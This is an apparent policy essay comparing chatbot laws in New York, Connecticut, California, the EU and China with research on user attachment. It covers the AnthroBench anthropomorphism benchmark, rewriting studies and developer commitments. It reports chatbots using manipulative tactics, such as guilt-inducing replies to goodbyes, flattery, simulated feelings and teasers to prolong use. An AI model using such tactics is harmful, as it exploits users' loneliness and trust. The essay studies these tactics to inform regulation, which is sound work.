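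Other laws mainly aim to keep users from mistaking a chatbot for a human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure, except where the use of AI is obvious.

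The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) sets more frequent reminders but has a similar exception. If a reasonable user would take the chatbot for a person, the operator must either display a permanent label or give a notice at the start of the day's first conversation and then every hour to minors and every three hours to adults. An operator whose companion is plainly a chatbot may therefore not have to give a 14-year-old hourly reminders.

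These rules fit the evidence poorly. Most users already know they are talking to a machine, and the experiments on labels suggest that reminding them changes little. The timing is also questionable, because someone who opens an app nine times a day for 20 minutes each time talks to it for three hours without triggering a three-hourly reminder. Yet in Milton and colleagues' survey, frequent use was a better sign of dependence than long sessions, though attachment may follow another pattern.

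### Claims to be human or to have feelings

Connecticut will require reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from claiming to be human, for users of any age. New York will go much further for users under 18. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including output suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, output implying a personal or professional relationship, personal opinions, flattery, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

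This list applies well beyond companion apps, because the law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. It forbids playing a "real or fictional individual or character that is human", so a general-purpose chatbot apparently couldn't answer a 16-year-old's history questions as Abraham Lincoln. If the same student asked which of two opening paragraphs was better, "I prefer the second" would be a personal opinion. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal.

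The law also bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. It has no explicit exception for safety, so if a girl mentions on Monday that she has thought about suicide, it isn't clear that the chatbot may take this into account on Tuesday. Connecticut requires a different, more clinical response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts again after a first referral, which is hard for a chatbot to give if it has no record of the referral.

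### Tactics that prolong use

Connecticut's rules for minors contain the most specific list of tactics. Operators must have measures to stop a companion from excessively praising a minor, building a romantic bond, encouraging secrecy from parents, or simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave. The last tactic closely matches the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

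Connecticut's act doesn't name the most effective tactic in the experiment, which was hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say. A broader clause about discouraging breaks may cover it. The act applies only to tactics "intended to extend interaction", and that intent will be hard to prove when a user wrote the chatbot's character, such as a possessive boyfriend. An operator complies if its measures meet or exceed "industry standards", which the act doesn't describe.

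Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults too, but sets a high threshold. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. It doesn't mention loneliness, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as a social situation. Keeping someone in a chat for another 90 seconds would hardly be significant harm, but doing so every night for a year might contribute to it.

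China's draft rules directly address users' attachment to chatbots. They bar companies from designing chatbots to replace social contact or induce dependence, and require them to let users leave easily and to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

### The rules beside the evidence

| What the rules target | Where | What the studies found | How well the two fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a chatbot for a person | New York, California, Connecticut, EU | Nearly everyone already knew, and a label had almost no effect | Poorly, since the notices don't reveal what the chatbot is meant to achieve |
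| Long sessions | New York, California, Connecticut, China | No trial has randomly assigned reminders over several weeks | Unknown |
| Claims to have feelings | New York, for minors | Emotional language had the largest effect of any single cue in short experiments | Well, though nobody has tested removing only these claims for weeks |
| Flattery and excessive praise | New York and Connecticut, for minors | Warmth, which included flattery, raised attachment over four weeks | Well, but the legal terms are vague |
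| Memory of personal matters | New York, for minors | Two trials found no clear effect on closeness | Poorly, since the most precise limit applies to a cue with little evidence against it |
| Emotional pressure at goodbye | New York and Connecticut, for minors | People stayed slightly longer, and many disliked it | Fairly well, but curiosity was more effective |
| Names, pictures and voices | No rule singles them out | Small or no effects | Well |

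The largest gap in the evidence concerns age, because the strictest rules protect people under 18 but nearly all the trials recruited adults. Kim and colleagues studied adolescents, but only briefly. Legislators needn't wait for a trial on children, since it would expose children to the suspected risk. But they can't claim to know how much any of these rules will reduce attachment.

### Scoring a chatbot's behaviour

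A regulator enforcing a rule against flattery or simulated feeling needs a way to measure these behaviours. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* offers one, AnthroBench, which covers 14 behaviours in four categories: building a relationship with the user, claiming to be a person, claiming a body, and claiming inner states such as emotions.

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight situations ranging from a chat between friends to planning a trip. A language model playing the user opened with one of these 960 messages and talked with the tested chatbot for five turns. Three language models then judged whether each of the 4,800 replies contained each of 13 behaviours. Each judge answered three times, and its most frequent answer became its vote. A behaviour counted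 as present if at least two of the three judges voted that it was. The researchers measured the fourteenth behaviour, use of first-person pronouns, by counting words. The resulting profile shows how often each behaviour occurs, with no single score to pass or fail.

The four models they tested, all from 2024, had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most common category, and every model validated the user's feelings or views in more than half of its messages. Claims to have a body or a childhood were much rarer, which the researchers think reflects how companies train their models. So a law against claiming to be human mostly forbids what developers of general-purpose chatbots already try to prevent. These developers leave in the behaviours closest to warmth, which has the best evidence of increasing attachment.

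Testing a chatbot with single questions would miss much of its human-like behaviour, because for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn. After one human-like reply, another was also more likely in the next turn. The researchers suggest that such replies set a pattern, but some topics may simply invite them throughout a conversation.

To check that the benchmark's profiles match how people perceive chatbots, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of the 14 behaviours. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports the benchmark as a measure of designed human-likeness, but it doesn't show which behaviours made the difference or whether any of them led to attachment.

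A regulator would also need to know how many violations the judges miss. The researchers report that for most behaviours, over 85% of the replies the judges flagged did contain the behaviour, but this figure doesn't measure how many violations they failed to flag. A test can also miss rare violations entirely. If a forbidden reply occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 960 conversations has a 38% chance (0.999⁹⁶⁰) of containing none. And if 960 conversations contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. New York's law applies to output "at any point" in an interaction, and no sample can show that a chatbot meets that standard. A realistic standard would set a maximum rate, with a lower one for more dangerous behaviours.

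### Making text less human-like

Developers would also need to know how to change the chatbot's replies. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) collected ideas from 20 earlier papers and asked 350 Americans to rewrite language models' replies to seem less human. They identified 28 kinds of change, 13 of which came only from the participants. Some are obvious, such as removing "I", expressions of sympathy and claims of physical experience. Others are less obvious, such as removing follow-up questions, advice or information that the user hadn't asked for.

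The rewrites show why a law that regulates cues one by one is hard to apply. A phrase as short as "I'm sorry" contains several cues, since it expresses an emotion, sympathy and a sense of self. Participants also disagreed about whether expressing uncertainty makes a chatbot seem more human. Some removed expressions of uncertainty, reasoning that only a mind can doubt, while others added them so that the chatbot wouldn't seem to hold an opinion. Some also corrected factual errors because making mistakes seemed human.

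Disclosure can also fail to remove human-like cues. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still gives it a human-like past. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether any of the 28 changes works. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

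A good test of a standard would have two stages. A benchmark would first check that a chatbot complies, using longer conversations than AnthroBench's and simulated users who try to persuade the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Researchers would then randomly assign people to spend several weeks using either the compliant version or the one on sale, and measure attachment, usefulness and mood. If the chatbot passed the first stage but its users became just as attached as users of the version on sale, the standard would be regulating the wrong behaviour.

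### What developers have promised

Some companies already have policies on emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. In an automated test of difficult conversations about reliance, the updated GPT-5 scored 97% for compliance with the company's aims, up from 50% for the previous version. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, they should also support users' relationships with other people.

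Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It also says that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support. Character.AI instead ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

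These commitments are welcome, but most would be hard for outsiders to check because the company itself defines unhealthy reliance, writes the test and grades the results. OpenAI's 97% figure describes the chatbot's replies and doesn't show that users became less attached. None of these documents sets a measurable limit on warmth.

### Banning particular cues

A ban is easiest to justify when a cue deceives or pressures users and they would lose little without it. Examples include chatbots claiming to be human and replying to goodbyes in ways that make users feel guilty. Many users already dislike being pressured to stay.

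Warmth is different because users enjoy it, although the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit to their emotional or social health. For adults, enjoyment is a good enough reason not to ban a design feature whose average harm seems modest.

A broad ban on human-like cues can also cost minors access to the chatbot itself. DLA Piper notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because its prohibitions might have ended children's use of conversational chatbots altogether. New York's law carries a similar risk. If a company can't reliably stop its model from expressing opinions or sympathy, its safest option is to block minors, including those who use the chatbot for homework. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California has since limited how long minors can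 talk to chatbots. This limit, which OpenAI supported, is closer to regulating exposure than design.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object to universal limits because the same human-like design had different effects in different countries. Those results are too tentative to rule out limits, but they are a good reason to test a standard locally before copying it. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues that also found cultural differences in how people see robots. Among East Asian participants, belief that objects can have spirits was associated with attributing thought to robots but not emotion, while among Western participants it was associated with attributing emotion but not thought. A ban on claims to have feelings might therefore work better in some places than in others.

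### Limiting their strength by default

A standard could require chatbots to start out fairly neutral and let adults turn the warmth up, rather than ban warmth altogether. ChatGPT users have been able to adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis since December 2025, but no rule specifies where those settings should start.

A low-warmth default would leave adults free to choose a warmer chatbot. It would mostly protect people who never chose a companion, such as the worker in Shi and colleagues' example who only wanted help with an email. But people who badly want company would probably turn the warmth up on the first day, so the default would do least for some of the users most likely to become attached. Companies could also weaken it by prompting everyone to switch, so a rule would have to cover those prompts too.

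Limits on human-like cues would probably have little effect on attachment to ordinary assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm and cold settings were on average 1.5 units apart, and separation distress differed by about 6 points out of 100. The median model of 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, so if distress changes in proportion, moving it to zero would lower distress by only about 1 point. Limits might reduce distress more for companion apps, but they should be set well below +0.5, where attachment peaked in the trial. Regulators would need finer measurements than the trial's five settings to choose an exact limit.

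Regulators also couldn't require a particular setting, because the steering vector is specific to one model and most companies don't let outsiders alter their models. They would have to base the limit on the chatbot's output, measured with something like AnthroBench. For minors, the test should include users who ask for more warmth, because the chatbot would have to stay at or below its default level even when asked.

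### Screening for vulnerable users

The third approach changes the design only for people at risk. This seems efficient if a few users suffer most of the harm, but the company has to work out who they are.

The known traits aren't good enough to identify strongly attached users. Even the wish for company leaves most of the differences in attachment between Replika users unexplained. Signs of attachment in conversations would be more direct evidence, but strong attachment is so rare that a detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of strongly attached users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are strongly attached, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 4,990, so fewer than 3 in 100 flagged users would be strongly attached.

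The response to a flag must therefore do little harm to the other 97. Operators could make the chatbot slightly less warm or have it mention other sources of support, but locking the account would do too much harm. California's new law requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. This is easier to defend because someone could die if a real threat is missed, but some teenagers may stop confiding in anyone if they expect an alert.

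Screening for attachment also reduces privacy, because a company has to analyse people's most personal conversations over time. The results would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell things to lonely people. China's draft accepts this loss of privacy by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. New York's ban on using minors' earlier disclosures, by contrast, favours privacy. Connecticut's standard requires an operator to act if it has "reason to believe" a user is a minor, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that this may require companies to take account of contextual signals. Companies may therefore study all their users to comply with a law meant only for children.

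Checking age is less intrusive than checking loneliness, but it still has drawbacks. In New York, an operator may provide the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and an adult's own word won't be enough. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must offer several methods, including one without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. Adults who decline to prove their age will get the version without the banned features, so in practice the ban for children will limit these adults by default. The law could also let researchers compare otherwise similar users inside and outside the state.

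Of the three approaches, default limits have the best support for adults, because they limit a chatbot's warmth without requiring anyone to read users' conversations for signs of need. Narrow bans on chatbots claiming to be human or pressuring people who want to leave would take little away from users and could apply at any age. Screening makes most sense for suicidal crises, where the danger is great enough to justify false alarms and intrusion.
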